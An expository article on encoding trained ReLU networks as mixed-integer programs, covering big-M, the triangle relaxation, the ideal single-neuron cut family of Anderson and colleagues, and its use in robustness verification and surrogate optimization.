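# Strong mixed-integer programming formulations of trained ReLU networks

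## How a trained ReLU network becomes a mixed-integer program

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a ReLU network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies this function, so a neuron with inputs x, weights w and bias b outputs y = max(0, w·x + b). The weights and biases are fixed after training, and the network is then a function with many linear pieces.

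A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. One such variable per neuron can indicate which of the two pieces of the ReLU applies, which turns a trained network into a MIP without approximation. General-purpose solvers can then prove properties of the network or optimize over it. There are several ways to write the program, and the choice greatly affects how long the solver takes. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gave the strongest possible encoding of a single neuron whose inputs each lie in a known interval. This encoding improves on an older, simpler one called big-M.

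### Two tasks and why they are hard

An image classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels can change that choice, producing what researchers call an adversarial example. Suppose the network correctly gives an image the label i, and write F_i for the score of that label. To check whether any nearby image gets the label j instead, Anderson and colleagues maximize F_j − F_i over the box of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. If the maximum is below zero, label i scores higher than label j everywhere in the box. Handwritten digits have ten labels, so checking one image against every other label takes nine such problems.

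The other task is to find the input that makes a trained model's output as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a network may estimate the value of each action, and the task is to find the action with the highest estimate. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. Their network had only three hidden layers of eight ReLUs, and the solver found a provably optimal image within a second. A preliminary gradient-based search often failed to find any meaningful input with an activation above zero.

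Gradient searches are also the usual way to attack a classifier. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared a strong attack, projected gradient descent, with an exact solver on a digit classifier. Each image pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4. The attack found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the test images, while the exact solver found them for 48.98% and proved that the rest had none. The attack therefore missed an adversarial example for nearly one image in ten.

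A dual bound is a proven limit on the best possible objective value, and a negative one proves robustness. If a solver shows that F_j − F_i can never exceed −0.3 in the box, no image in the box gets the label j. The true maximum may be much lower than −0.3, but the solver doesn't need to find it.

Getting such a bound is hard in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every instance unless P = NP. A construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why. Each vertex of a graph gets an input between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |x_i − x_j| over all edges. Two ReLUs per edge suffice, because |x_i − x_j| = max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i). Moving each input in turn to whichever of 0 or 1 gives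 the larger total never lowers it, so the maximum is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups. Finding that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

The ReLU makes verification hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if neurons only passed on their weighted sums, the problem would reduce to a linear program. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer. It is easy with one neuron per layer, and widths two and three remain open. Soltanalian showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, hard cases remain even with random noise on the weights, since no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

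Typical trained networks may still be tractable. Better hardware and algorithms have together made MIP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026).

### How a solver proves a bound

Linear programs, which have no whole-number variables, are much easier to solve than MIPs. A MIP solver therefore begins by letting each 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program called the LP relaxation. Every solution of the MIP satisfies the relaxation, but so do many points that correspond to no actual run of the network. The relaxation's maximum is a dual bound, meaning that it is at least as large as the MIP's maximum.

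An LP solver also returns evidence for its bound, in the form of a nonnegative multiplier for each constraint. Scaling each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results yields the bound. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes a checker that validates these multipliers in exact rational arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the solver's rounding. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, had already warned that floating-point errors could make an unsafe network look safe, and they added small tolerances between the layers for that reason.

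The first bound is often too weak. It might be +2, for example, when the true maximum is −1. The solver then uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose binary variable has a fractional value and splits the problem into two subproblems, fixing the variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. Each subproblem has its own LP relaxation and bound. The solver discards a subproblem once its bound falls below zero or, in a general maximization, once it falls to the value of the best solution found so far, and keeps splitting the rest. Katz and colleagues note that naive case splitting on n ReLUs can end in 2^n subproblems, so the solver needs to discard large parts of the search early, which requires a tight relaxation.

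A solver can also tighten the relaxation without splitting, by adding cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every true solution satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The separation problem is to find an inequality in a given family that the current point violates, or to show that there is none.

Finding even one feasible solution is difficult for many MIPs, but it is easy for a trained network. Fischetti and Jo observe that any permitted input gives a feasible solution, because a forward pass through the network determines all the other variables. Much of the computational work goes into the dual bound.

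### The big-M encoding

Write f(x) = w·x + b for the weighted sum of one neuron, bias included. Suppose that l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every input in the box, with l below zero and u above it. The numbers l and u are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. The big-M formulation uses one binary variable z and four constraints:

| Constraint | With z = 0 | With z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ f(x) | y ≥ f(x) | y ≥ f(x) |
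| y ≤ u·z | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ u (always true) |
| y ≤ f(x) − l·(1 − z) | y ≤ f(x) − l (no restriction) | y ≤ f(x) |

When z = 0, the first and third lines force y = 0, and the second then requires f(x) ≤ 0, which is the flat piece of the ReLU. The fourth line has no effect, because f(x) − l is never negative. When z = 1, the second and fourth lines give y = f(x), and the first requires f(x) ≥ 0, which is the sloping piece. At f(x) = 0, both values of z work and give the same output. Writing these constraints for every neuron, with each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs, encodes the whole network.

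The constants l and u come from interval arithmetic. The upper bound u is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, with each input set to the upper end of its interval if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. The opposite choices give l. For f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. The neuron's output after the ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.5, and these limits serve as input bounds for the next layer.

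In the first layer this calculation is exact, since the pixels vary independently. Deeper in the network the bounds become loose, because interval arithmetic assumes that two neurons that depend on the same pixels can reach their upper limits together, which may be impossible. Solving a small linear program for each bound gives a tighter result but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only where the sign of f(x) is still in doubt.

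The signs of the bounds l and u determine whether a neuron needs the binary variable z. The neuron outputs 0 throughout the box if u ≤ 0, and f(x) throughout if l ≥ 0. In either case the neuron is called stable, and a single linear equation replaces the four constraints. Only unstable neurons, whose bounds lie on both sides of zero, need a z. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found about 121 unstable neurons per image on average when each pixel could move by 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 unstable neurons, and verification took 136 seconds.

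The encoding was developed in several papers from 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti used a single "sufficiently large" constant M in place of both −l and u, hence the name "big-M". Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used interval arithmetic to compute a separate M for each neuron, because a large M weakens the LP relaxation. Fischetti and Jo separated the two constants and tightened them layer by layer with small auxiliary MIPs. On a network with 54 hidden units, this raised the share of adversarial-example problems solved within five minutes from 24% to 98%. Tjeng and colleagues also used separate constants and recomputed them for the small box around each image. Replacing these with one symmetric constant per neuron increased the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

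### Eliminating the binary variable

What does the relaxation look like to somebody who cares only about the inputs and the output? Let z be any number between 0 and 1 and hold f(x) fixed. Two constraints limit y from above. The limit u·z rises as z grows, while the limit f(x) − l·(1 − z) falls, since l is negative. The largest possible y is where they meet:

u·z = f(x) − l·(1 − z), so z = (f(x) − l)/(u − l).

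Putting this value back into u·z gives

y ≤ u·(f(x) − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x), this inequality describes a triangle in the plane of f(x) and y, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced it directly as a linear approximation of the ReLU, without any binary variable. It is called the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after Ehlers's solver, and many later verifiers build on it. Gokavarapu proves that every point satisfying the relaxed big-M constraints lies in the triangle, and that every point in the triangle satisfies those constraints for some z.

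The same calculation shows how an overly large constant loosens the relaxation. If a single constant M replaces both −l and u, y can be as large as (f(x) + M)/2. For the neuron x1 + x2 − 1.5 at x = (1, 0), f(x) = −0.5 and the true output is 0, but with M = 100 the relaxation allows y to reach 49.75. With the correct l and u, the maximum is 0.25.

### Where big-M is weak

The bounds l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 are exact, so the leftover 0.25 does not come from loose bounds. The tightest relaxation that linear constraints can give is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the true input-output points. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU as a function of the single number f(x). Anderson and colleagues confirm that big-M cannot be improved for a neuron with one input. When f(x) combines several inputs, big-M can be looser than the convex hull, as Tjeng and colleagues had already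 remarked.

The paper's first example is the neuron above. The point (1, 0) is a corner of the unit square, so it is not an average of other points in the square, and the hull contains only the true output there, y = 0. The big-M relaxation also admits y = 0.25, with z = 0.5.

The error can be far larger when a neuron adds up an even number η of inputs, each between −γ and γ, so that l = −γη and u = γη. If the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, they cancel, so f(x) = 0 and the neuron outputs 0. This point is again a corner of the box, so the hull is exact there, but the triangle inequality allows y to reach γη·γη/(2γη) = γη/2. For a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a small digit image with unit weights, and γ = 0.1, this bound is 39.2, while the correct output is 0. Even with the number of inputs fixed, widening the box can make the gap arbitrarily large.

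Both failures occur because the big-M constraints limit y only through the value of f(x). In the small example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give f(x) = −0.5. At (0.5, 0.5), an output of 0.25 belongs to the hull, since (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (0, 0), where the neuron outputs 0, and (1, 1), where it outputs 0.5. Any relaxation written in terms of f(x) alone must therefore allow 0.25 at (1, 0) too. An inequality that treats the inputs separately can set different limits at the two points. Anderson and colleagues give y ≤ 0.5·x2, which holds for every true output on the square and limits y to 0 at (1, 0).

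## The strongest encoding of a single neuron

The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 corrects the big-M relaxation at one corner of the unit square. For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, we need a systematic way to generate such inequalities, and Anderson and colleagues found a complete family of them. Their first paper derives this family by eliminating variables from a larger formulation. The 2020 version, written with Will Ma, derives it from a general method for the maximum of several linear functions.

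### Measures of strength

Anderson and colleagues use three terms for the strength of a formulation and its inequalities. A formulation is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected onto the input and output variables, is the convex hull of the true input-output points. It is ideal if the binary variables equal 0 or 1 at every corner of the LP relaxation. An inequality is facet-defining if the points that satisfy it with equality form a face one dimension smaller than the relaxation itself. Dropping such an inequality makes the relaxation larger.

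Every ideal formulation is sharp. Any point of a bounded LP relaxation is a weighted average of the relaxation's corners. If z is 0 or 1 at each corner, the corners are all true input-output points, so their averages lie in the convex hull. A sharp formulation need not be ideal, as the running example will show. Ideal formulations also have a practical advantage, because the simplex method for linear programs returns a corner. For a problem with one neuron and no other constraints, that corner already solves the MIP, so the solver never has to branch.

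### Copying the inputs

There is a standard way to get an ideal formulation, which goes back to Balas's work on unions of polyhedra. It is an extended formulation, meaning that it gains strength from additional continuous variables. Each neuron gets two copies of its input vector: x⁰ for the case where the neuron is off and x¹ for the case where it is on. With L and U for the lower and upper ends of the input box, the constraints are:

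| Constraint | With z = 0 | With z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = x⁰ + x¹ | x = x⁰ | x = x¹ |
| L·(1 − z) ≤ x⁰ ≤ U·(1 − z) | x⁰ lies in the box | x⁰ = 0 |
| L·z ≤ x¹ ≤ U·z | x¹ = 0 | x¹ lies in the box |
| w·x⁰ + b·(1 − z) ≤ 0 | f(x) ≤ 0 | always true |
| y = w·x¹ + b·z and y ≥ 0 | y = 0 | y = f(x) ≥ 0 |

Now let z be 0.25. Then x⁰/0.75 is an input in the box at which the neuron is off, and x¹/0.25 is one at which it is on. The point x is the average of these two inputs with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and y is the same weighted average of their outputs. Every point with fractional z is likewise an average of true points with z = 0 and z = 1, so it can't be a corner, and the formulation is ideal.

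Substituting x¹ = x − x⁰ eliminates one of the two copies of x, but each neuron still needs its own copy of the whole previous layer. The number of continuous variables therefore grows with the product of adjacent layer widths. A network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons needs 784 + 100·785 + 100·101 = 89,384 continuous variables, compared with 984 for big-M.

Besides their size, formulations of this kind may have another drawback, which is that they do worse than expected in branch and bound. Anderson and colleagues report this as a folklore observation among MIP researchers. They suspect the cause is degeneracy, in which many constraints meet at the same corner and the simplex method can take steps without making progress.

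*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes compromise formulations that divide the weighted inputs into P groups and copy only each group's total. With a single group, the relaxation is as tight as big-M, and with one group per input, it is as tight as the full extended formulation. Intermediate values of P can outperform both extremes.

### Eliminating the copies

Anderson and colleagues remove all the copies while keeping the full strength. They do this with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a system of linear inequalities by pairing each lower bound on it with each upper bound.

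Suppose first that all weights are positive. Substituting x⁰ = x − x¹ turns the condition that the first copy is off into f(x) − y ≤ 0, which is the familiar y ≥ f(x). It also leaves each entry of x¹ with two upper limits:

x¹_i ≤ U_i·z and x¹_i ≤ x_i − L_i·(1 − z).

Since y = Σ w_i·x¹_i + b·z, the output is largest when every copy takes the smaller of its two limits:

y ≤ Σ w_i·min(U_i·z, x_i − L_i·(1 − z)) + b·z.

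The minimum makes the condition nonlinear, but a number is at most the minimum of two others exactly when it is at most each of them. The condition is therefore equivalent to a set of linear inequalities, one for each way of choosing one of the two limits for every input. Let I be the set of inputs for which we choose the second limit.

Negative weights only swap the ends of the intervals. Define Ľ_i as the end of input i's interval that makes w_i·x_i smallest, so Ľ_i = L_i if w_i ≥ 0 and Ľ_i = U_i otherwise. Let Ǔ_i be the opposite end. The result is one inequality for every subset I of the inputs:

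y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} w_i Ǔ_i)z.

This family, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x), the box and the requirement that z is 0 or 1, is an ideal formulation of the neuron. Like big-M, it uses only the variables x, y and z. Eliminating the copies does not weaken the formulation, because any (x, y, z) that satisfies the relaxed system can still be completed with suitable copies, and so is an average of true points.

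The lower limits on the copies produce a second family of inequalities, which bound y from below but are redundant. For positive weights, each has the form y ≥ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − U_i) + c·z, where c is the value of f at some corner of the box. The sum is never positive, so if c ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most 0 and y ≥ 0 implies the inequality. If c > 0, the right-hand side is largest at z = 1, where it is at most f(x), so y ≥ f(x) implies the inequality.

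The two upper constraints of big-M belong to the main family. The interval-arithmetic bounds are l = w·Ľ + b and u = w·Ǔ + b. When I is empty, the family's inequality becomes y ≤ u·z. When I contains every input, it becomes y ≤ w·x − w·Ľ(1 − z) + b·z, which rearranges to y ≤ f(x) − l·(1 − z). Big-M thus uses two of the family's 2^η inequalities, where η is the neuron's number of inputs. For 784 inputs, the family has about 10^236 inequalities.

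Anderson and colleagues prove that no smaller selection of these inequalities would suffice, provided that the neuron is unstable and inputs with zero weight are not counted. Fix a subset I. Two true points satisfy its inequality with equality: all inputs at Ľ with the neuron off, and all inputs at Ǔ with the neuron on. From the first point, any input outside I can move slightly into its interval. The neuron stays off, and the equality still holds because only inputs in I matter when z = 0. From the second point, any input in I can move slightly while the neuron stays on, and the equality still holds because y changes along with f(x). Together with the two starting points, these moves give η + 2 points, which the proof shows are affinely independent. A facet of an (η + 2)-dimensional relaxation requires exactly that many, so every inequality in the family is facet-defining.

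### Finding a violated inequality

No solver can load 10^236 constraints, but it doesn't need to. Given a point (x, y, z) from the current LP relaxation, it needs only the most violated inequality. All members of the family have the same left-hand side, y, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. Each input contributes to that side separately: w_i(x_i − Ľ_i(1 − z)) if it is in I and w_i·Ǔ_i·z if it is not. The solver picks the smaller contribution for each input, which puts i in I exactly when

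w_i·x_i < w_i(Ľ_i(1 − z) + Ǔ_i·z).

The expression in parentheses is a threshold that moves from Ľ_i to Ǔ_i as z rises from 0 to 1. One comparison per input determines the subset, so separation takes time linear in η. If the resulting inequality holds at the point, all the others do too.

Anderson and colleagues therefore start from the big-M formulation and add violated inequalities as cuts. After solving the LP relaxation, the solver applies the rule to each unstable neuron, adds any violated inequalities it finds, and solves the relaxation again.

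For the neuron f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, both weights are 1, so Ľ = (0, 0) and Ǔ = (1, 1). The family has four members:

| Subset I | Inequality | Limit on y at x = (1, 0), z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | y ≤ 0.5z | 0.25 |
| {1} | y ≤ x1 − 0.5z | 0.75 |
| {2} | y ≤ x2 − 0.5z | −0.25 |
| {1, 2} | y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z | 0.25 |

The first and last inequalities are the big-M constraints, and the false point x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5 satisfies both. At z = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for both inputs. Since x1 = 1 is above it and x2 = 0 is below it, the rule gives I = {2}. The inequality for this set requires y ≤ −0.25, so the point violates it by 0.5. None of the other three inequalities excludes the point.

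At x = (1, 0) the new inequality becomes y ≤ −0.5z. Since y can't be negative, both z and y must be 0, which is correct. Adding the inequalities for ∅ and {2} cancels z and gives 2y ≤ x2, or y ≤ 0.5·x2, the inequality from Anderson and colleagues' first example. Adding those for ∅ and {1} gives y ≤ 0.5·x1 in the same way.

These two inequalities also show the difference between a sharp formulation and an ideal one. Adding them to big-M gives a sharp formulation, because together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x) they describe the convex hull over the square. This formulation still admits the point x = (1, 0.5), y = 0.25, z = 0.8. The values of x and y lie in the convex hull, since x is halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the neuron outputs 0 and 0.5. However, z = 0.8 is not valid with them, because the inequality for I = {2} then limits y to at most 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The relaxation is therefore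 larger than the ideal one and must have a corner at which z is fractional.

### Maxima of several functions

A ReLU takes the maximum of two linear functions, f(x) and 0. Other parts of a network, such as the max pooling layers common in image classifiers, take the maximum of more than two. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small window, so a 2×2 window gives a maximum of four functions and a 3×3 window gives a maximum of nine. The 2020 paper covers the maximum of any number d of linear functions f^k(x) = w^k·x + b^k over a bounded region D with flat sides.

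The method uses d binary variables z_1, …, z_d that add up to 1, with z_k = 1 when f^k is the largest. Anderson and colleagues label every input-output point with these values and take the convex hull of the labelled points, which is called the Cayley embedding. Fixing a label recovers exactly the piece of the function with that label. The inequalities that describe this hull are therefore an ideal formulation.

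Duality for linear programs provides the list. For every vector α with one entry per input, the upper limit on y is

y ≤ α·x + Σ_k (max_{x'∈D_k} (w^k − α)·x' + b^k)·z_k,

where D_k is the part of D on which f^k is largest. It is easy to see that this holds for every true point. If z_k = 1, then y = w^k·x + b^k = α·x + (w^k − α)·x + b^k, and the maximum is at least as large as the middle term. A similar family bounds y from below.

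There are infinitely many vectors α, and the maximum over D_k may require solving a linear program even when D is a box. The paper therefore maximizes over all of D in the upper limits, and replaces the lower limits with the requirement that y be at least f^k(x) for every k. When D is a box, each maximum can be found by choosing one end of each interval. It is also enough to consider vectors α whose entry for each input equals that input's weight in one of the d functions, which leaves d^η inequalities. If the weights are sorted in advance, finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to η·d.

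For d = 2, the formulation is still ideal after the replacement. Setting f² = 0 gives the ReLU, where each entry of α is either w_i or 0, and I is the set of inputs whose entry is w_i. For larger d, the formulation may not be ideal, but it is hereditarily sharp, meaning it remains sharp after the solver fixes any of its binary variables. A formulation that is sharp but not hereditarily sharp can lose its sharpness during branch and bound.

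Even the simplest members of the family, in which α equals the weight vector of a single function, improve on earlier encodings. They form a big-M formulation whose constants depend on the largest difference between two functions. Tjeng and colleagues instead bound this difference by maximizing one function and minimizing the other separately. For 10x1 + x2 and 10x1 + x3, with inputs between 0 and 1, the separate calculation gives 11, although the functions never differ by more than 1.

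The case d = 2 also gives an ideal formulation with linear-time separation for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Another application is categorical data, where a network usually receives one input per category, with the input for the actual category set to 1 and the rest to 0. In a DNA sequence, for example, each position has four inputs, one for each possible base, and they add up to 1. Box constraints don't enforce that sum. Anderson and colleagues give an ideal formulation of the ReLU that does, and separation again takes linear time in the number of inputs once the weights are sorted.

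### Limits of a single-neuron encoding

Encoding every neuron ideally does not make the encoding of the network ideal. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, v) for the same v between −1 and 1, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0. Each neuron has a single input, so even big-M is ideal for each. Yet at v = 0 the LP relaxation allows each neuron any output from 0 to 0.5, independently of the other, and the bound on the difference is 0.5. No inequality about one neuron can remove this error, because each neuron's output is permissible on its own.

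An ideal formulation of the whole network would have to account for every combination of neurons that are on and off, and the number of combinations is exponential, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Some relaxations account for part of this by treating a group of neurons jointly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) distinguishes these from methods that process each ReLU separately and so disregard dependence between neurons. According to *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024), the exact hull of a group is also usually impractical to compute, so the joint methods combine only a few neurons at a time.

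The second limit is that the original family cannot use pre-activation bounds tighter than those interval arithmetic gives over the box. Its members for the empty and full subsets contain the interval-arithmetic values of l and u. Beyond the first layer, linear programs often give tighter bounds.

In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), De Palma, Behl and colleagues show that the loss can outweigh the gain. Their example is a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers of two neurons each. One neuron in the second layer computes h2 − 2·h1 before its ReLU, where h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3, from h1 = 0 and h2 = 3. But h2 reaches 3 only at an input where h1 is 1, so the two values can't occur together. A linear program over the first layer lowers the bound to 2.25, and the true maximum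 is 2.

The looser value also loosens the bound on the output. De Palma and colleagues seek a lower bound on the output, so higher is better. The original version of the "strongest" formulation gives −1.2857, and the triangle relaxation with the tighter pre-activation bounds gives −1.2273. The true minimum is −1.

De Palma and colleagues fix this by returning to the extended formulation and requiring the weighted sum of each copy to satisfy the tighter bounds. The "on" copy's weighted sum, including the bias, is y, so its upper bound becomes y ≤ u·z. The "off" copy's weighted sum is f(x) − y, so its lower bound becomes y ≤ f(x) − l·(1 − z). These are the big-M constraints with the better l and u, and the elimination otherwise proceeds as before. A solver that starts from big-M with the best bounds it has, then adds cuts from the family, gets a relaxation at least as tight as the triangle.

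## Solving verification and decision problems exactly

Adding cuts from the single-neuron family to the big-M formulation tightens its relaxation, but how much time this saves depends on the network, the solver and the quality of the bounds.

### A complete run on one neuron

Suppose the score difference F_j − F_i equals y − 0.6·x2 − 0.1, where y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5) is the earlier neuron on the unit square. (A second, stable neuron can carry x2 to the output.) The true maximum is −0.1, so label j never outscores label i, and the solver has to prove this.

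The LP relaxation of the big-M formulation reaches its maximum at x = (1, 0), y = 0.25 and z = 0.5, where the score difference is 0.15. Because this bound is positive, it does not complete the proof. The separation rule returns the inequality y ≤ x2 − 0.5z. Adding it lowers the relaxation's maximum to −0.1, which completes the proof.

Without the cut, the solver would have to branch. Fixing z = 0 gives a bound of −0.1 and fixing z = 1 gives −0.2, so the proof takes two more linear programs instead of one. The difference is trivial for a single neuron, but in a network with many unstable neurons, each early split the solver avoids can eliminate a large part of the search.

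For whole networks, Anderson and colleagues added the cuts through a callback, a function that the user writes and the solver runs during the search. The callback takes the current fractional solution, applies the separation rule to the neurons, and returns any violated inequalities. The solver then selects which to keep. This approach uses the solver's own cut management but gives the user little control over when separation happens. When further cuts no longer help enough, the solver branches. The cuts stay valid in every subproblem because they hold for every true input-output pair in the box.

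### The experiments on handwritten digits

The 2019 tests used networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each of two networks, Anderson and colleagues drew 100 random test images and paired each with a random wrong label. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2, a commercial solver, on a single thread with a 30-minute limit per problem.

The smaller network had two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by 16 ReLUs, and classified 97.2% of test images correctly. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The times below are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow runs than ordinary averages do. The remaining gap is the distance between the dual bound and the best solution at the end of the run.

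| Method | Mean time | Mean remaining gap | Problems on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |

Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts failed to finish on 79 of the 100 problems, and without cuts it finished none. The extended formulation ran out of time on only 19, so its extra variables were worthwhile at this size. The new cuts had the same strength without the extra variables and were about five times faster, even with Gurobi's own cuts turned off.

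In the 2020 paper, Anderson and colleagues repeated the test on a network of the same shape trained with L1 regularization, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so pushes many weights towards zero. The mean time fell to 9 seconds with the new cuts and to 435 seconds with big-M, while the extended formulation took 1,120 seconds. Smaller weights narrow the pre-activation bounds, so more neurons are stable and need no binary variable. Zero weights also leave an unstable neuron with fewer relevant inputs, which shrinks its family of inequalities.

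The larger network had 16 and 32 filters and 100 ReLUs in its dense layer, and each pixel could change by 10/256. The comparison for this network covers only the bound at the root, before branching. The big-M formulation without cuts gave an average bound of 302 in 3 seconds. The new cuts lowered this bound by 15% in 8 seconds, while Gurobi's own cuts lowered it by 18% in 613 seconds. Limited to 15 seconds, Gurobi's cuts lowered it by less than 4%. The extended formulation was so large that Gurobi could not solve even its LP relaxation within 30 minutes.

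The new cuts gave nearly the same improvement about 75 times faster, after only a few rounds of separation. But proving robustness requires a bound below zero, and the average bound on this network stayed above 240 with every method.

### What "exact" means on a computer

The MIP describes the network exactly in real arithmetic, but solvers compute with floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. With a typical tolerance of 10⁻⁵, a solver treats z = 10⁻⁵ as 0. If u = 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u·z then lets a neuron that should be off output 0.01, and later layers can amplify the error.

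Large constants make this worse. In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026), the pre-activation bounds of the networks with 20 layers of 102 neurons were about 10¹⁰ apart on average. With u = 10¹⁰, the same tolerance would let an inactive neuron output 100,000. Solvers also stop early by design. In *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, for example, Fang and Serra (2026) accepted any solution within 1% of the dual bound.

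The constraint multipliers that Gokavarapu's checker validates, called rational certificates, guard against rounding errors. For the one-neuron run above, three multipliers suffice:

- 1/2 for y ≤ 0.5z
- 1/2 for y ≤ x2 − 0.5z
- 1/10 for x2 ≥ 0

The first two give y ≤ 0.5·x2, and the third turns this into y ≤ 0.6·x2, so the score difference is at most −0.1. Checking this requires adding a few fractions. The checker must also confirm that the cut is valid, which it can do by recomputing the inequality from the weights, the box and the subset I.

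A run with branching needs one certificate for each subproblem that the solver discards. Each certificate shows that the subproblem's constraints contradict a nonnegative score difference by combining them into an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1/12. Gokavarapu proves that a certificate for a program with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero fractions, however many constraints the program has. Adding thousands of cuts therefore doesn't raise this limit, although the number of subproblems can still be exponential.

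Gokavarapu's worked examples have one or two neurons, so they show how the method works but not how much computation it needs on a trained network. Certificates also don't account for rounding errors in the deployed network, because the program models the network in real arithmetic.

### Finding the best input to a trained model

Decision problems use the same encoding but require finding the best input as well as a bound. For example, in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. A program can evaluate every action if there are only a few, but it has to solve an optimization problem if the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

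Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019) wrote this problem as a MIP in *CAQL*. The state is known, so it enters the first layer as a constant, and the permitted actions form the box. The problem arises throughout training because the target for each recorded step is the immediate reward plus a discount factor times the maximum of Q over actions in the next state. A gradient search that stops at a local maximum makes this target too low. Ryu, Chow and colleagues found that solving the problem exactly led to better policies than gradient ascent or random search, provided the network was expressive enough. But each training example needs its own MIP, so they also developed faster approximations.

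Engineers use trained networks as surrogates for parts of an optimization problem that are unknown or too hard to handle directly. Lastruccio and colleagues trained one to imitate a chemical plant that makes hydrogen-rich gas. The network's two inputs are the share of natural gas that bypasses the reactor and the ratio of gas to steam. The solver finds the values that maximize the hydrogen content of the product while keeping nitrogen at or below 34%.

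An exact optimum of a surrogate network may still be a poor decision, because the solver tends to pick inputs whose value the network overestimates. Fang and Serra measured this effect on an artificial advertising problem with a known revenue formula. The network's predicted revenue at the chosen budget was typically higher than the true revenue. The difference tended to shrink as the networks grew, at least among those with the best accuracy for their size.

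Surrogates often have few inputs, which makes them easier to optimize than image classifiers of similar size. Fang and Serra explain this by counting the possible on-off patterns of the neurons. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a line or, with more than two inputs, a hyperplane. With two inputs, five neurons can produce at most 16 of 32 patterns, and 100 neurons at most 5,051 of about 10³⁰. Branch and bound soon reaches combinations that no input can produce and discards them. With 784 pixels as inputs, this limit rules out none of the patterns of 100 neurons.

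### A compromise between size and strength

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2021) introduced the compromise formulations that copy only the weighted total of each group of inputs. With four groups, a neuron with 784 inputs needs four additional variables rather than 784.

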